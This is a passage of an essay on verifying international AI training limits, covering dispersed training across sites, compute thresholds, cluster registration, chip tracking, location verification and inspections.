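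The updates can be small too. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds of computing between exchanges as its reference case. Sending every parameter at 16 bits each in that time requires about 2.2 gigabits per second. But most parameters stay the same from one update to the next, so the learner can send only the changes. This worked in a live test over the public internet. *AuroraRL* (2026) uses the same property to train with GPUs in distant places and reports no loss of accuracy.

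These results support the claim that distance matters less here, but only for modest models. *ECHO-2* (2026) tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters over realistic long-distance connections. It spread out the rollouts but kept the learner in one place, so inspectors would still have a central site to look for. Nobody has shown how large that site would need to be for a frontier model.

More workers also put more strain on the learner's connection. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that sending updates can still use a lot of bandwidth when many workers share that connection. Workers that receive an update late keep making attempts with an outdated model, which can harm training.

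A violator may not need to pretrain a model before improving it this way, because developers have already released many large models for anyone to download. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts 50 to 100 models that had each taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train by mid-2025. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models.

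### Limits far below the frontier

What an agreement forbids also matters. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a firm limit on the size of a training run. The limits range from 10²⁴ operations, in the draft treaty, to 10²⁷. The 10-gigawatt run would be 50 times the highest limit and 50,000 times the lowest.

With H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, as in the earlier example, the number of chips that could reach each limit in 100 days is roughly as follows:

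| Limit on training | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |

At the lowest limit, splitting a run across sites makes little difference, because a single site with a few hundred chips could break the rule and satellites would probably miss it. Splitting matters most under a limit of 10²⁷, where a single site would be about as conspicuous as Google's and Microsoft's. But runs of that size usually train larger models on more chips, so the difficulties with memory, bandwidth and the number of learners are also greatest there.

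Even if nobody split a training run across sites, better algorithms would shrink the sites that inspectors have to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³, which is below even the lowest limit. Their draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

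### Registration thresholds

No agreement of this kind is in force. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the two countries could cooperate on verification. The published proposals are still useful for judging which rules would still work if training runs could be spread across small sites.

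The draft treaty would make countries declare every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so one undeclared cluster of that size poses little threat. Several working together would be a threat, and the definition of a cluster is meant to cover them. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

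The last condition is essential because a rule based on bandwidth alone could miss the kind of run that low-communication methods make possible. Microsoft's network carries up to 400 terabits per second, 16,000 times the 25-gigabit figure, but the connections in Google's test across four regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at RAND, similarly counts thousands of chips under one owner's control as a single large cluster, wherever the chips are.

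A threshold should also cover memory, because memory limits the size of the model that a site can train. Rahman recommended adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and the draft treaty now includes one. At 16 bytes per parameter, this holds at most 80 billion parameters, and fewer once intermediate results are stored. Rahman expects such a limit to make evasion more expensive and complicated, but not impossible.

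Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheater could get around any threshold by combining a small undeclared cluster with a little unreported use of declared ones, each too small to count as a violation. They suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the amount the agreement is meant to prevent.

Lower thresholds give inspectors many more datacenters to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of at most about 1,300 datacenters above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly the power that 100 H100s use. Most of these are ordinary datacenters with few AI chips, but inspectors can't always tell that from outside. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips would be relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Their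 own threshold of 16 chips is therefore far too low to enforce by looking for buildings.

### Chip tracking

Tracking the chips depends much less on the size of the sites. Inspectors would record every new AI chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery to a declared datacenter. Scher and Thiergart list several ways to do this, including factory inspections and *chain-of-custody* records, which document each transfer and storage of a component.

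Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of one essential manufacturing machine. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that under a low training limit, the search for hidden sites would fail first and chip tracking would keep working. If tracking worked well, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach those sites later.

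The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. By the count Koopmanschap and Barten use, analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The 10-gigawatt design would need 3.7 million GPUs, each more powerful than an H100, so that pool could not supply it. A run of 10²⁷ operations needs only about 290,000 H100s, so the number of missing chips does not rule it out, though they presumably belong to many different owners and would be hard to gather.

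The inefficiency of dispersed training helps inspectors. Rahman points out that a dispersed run needs more chips than a centralized one to produce the same model, and the more chips it needs, the harder it is to avoid using ones that someone is tracking.

Chips might also help show where they are. In one proposal that Rahman describes, a server in a known place sends a chip a coded message, and the chip replies. At the speed of light in fiber, a reply within 2 milliseconds would prove that the chip is within about 200 km of the server. Current chips lack this feature, and many could not be upgraded to add it, so it would mainly help with future chips.

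*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing American export controls. In November 2026, Congress was considering adding a bill on this, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill. The act would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips as verification. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told a congressman that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

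This bill would be only a partial model for an international agreement. The committee version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. It could expose smuggling, but other governments would learn nothing from it about chips that stay in the United States. An agreement between rivals would have to cover both countries' domestic chips.

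### Inspections and informants

The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to register their clusters, including the location, type and number of the chips. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Other countries could demand *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice visits to places they suspect.

Such inspections can't cover hundreds of sites. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. At that rate, visiting 1,000 suspected sites would take more than 55 years. Inspectors would need other evidence to choose a few sites, and would have to hope that records or equipment at one led them to the rest.

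People are a likely source of that evidence. Rahman argues that a dispersed run needs more staff to install and maintain the machines, each of whom could become a whistleblower. If each person who knew about the run had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 18% with 200 people and 86% with 2,000, or two people for each of 1,000 sites.

In practice, though, the chances that each person will talk are not independent, because a government could choose loyal staff, tell most of them very little and punish anyone who talked. Baker and colleagues therefore rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs and staff interviews as unclear, but consider them among the measures countries could introduce soonest. Monitoring devices in or beside the chips could give stronger assurance at declared sites, but they need more research before anyone could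 rely on them against a determined state.

The registration rule affects how much inspectors must prove when they find a site. If the site is small enough to be legal without registration, inspectors must show that it is working with other sites on a forbidden training run, which may be hard when each site exchanges little data. If the site should have been registered, the failure to register it is already a violation. The draft treaty also forbids countries from spreading their AI chips across so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, so inspectors could object to the spread itself without finding out what the chips were training.
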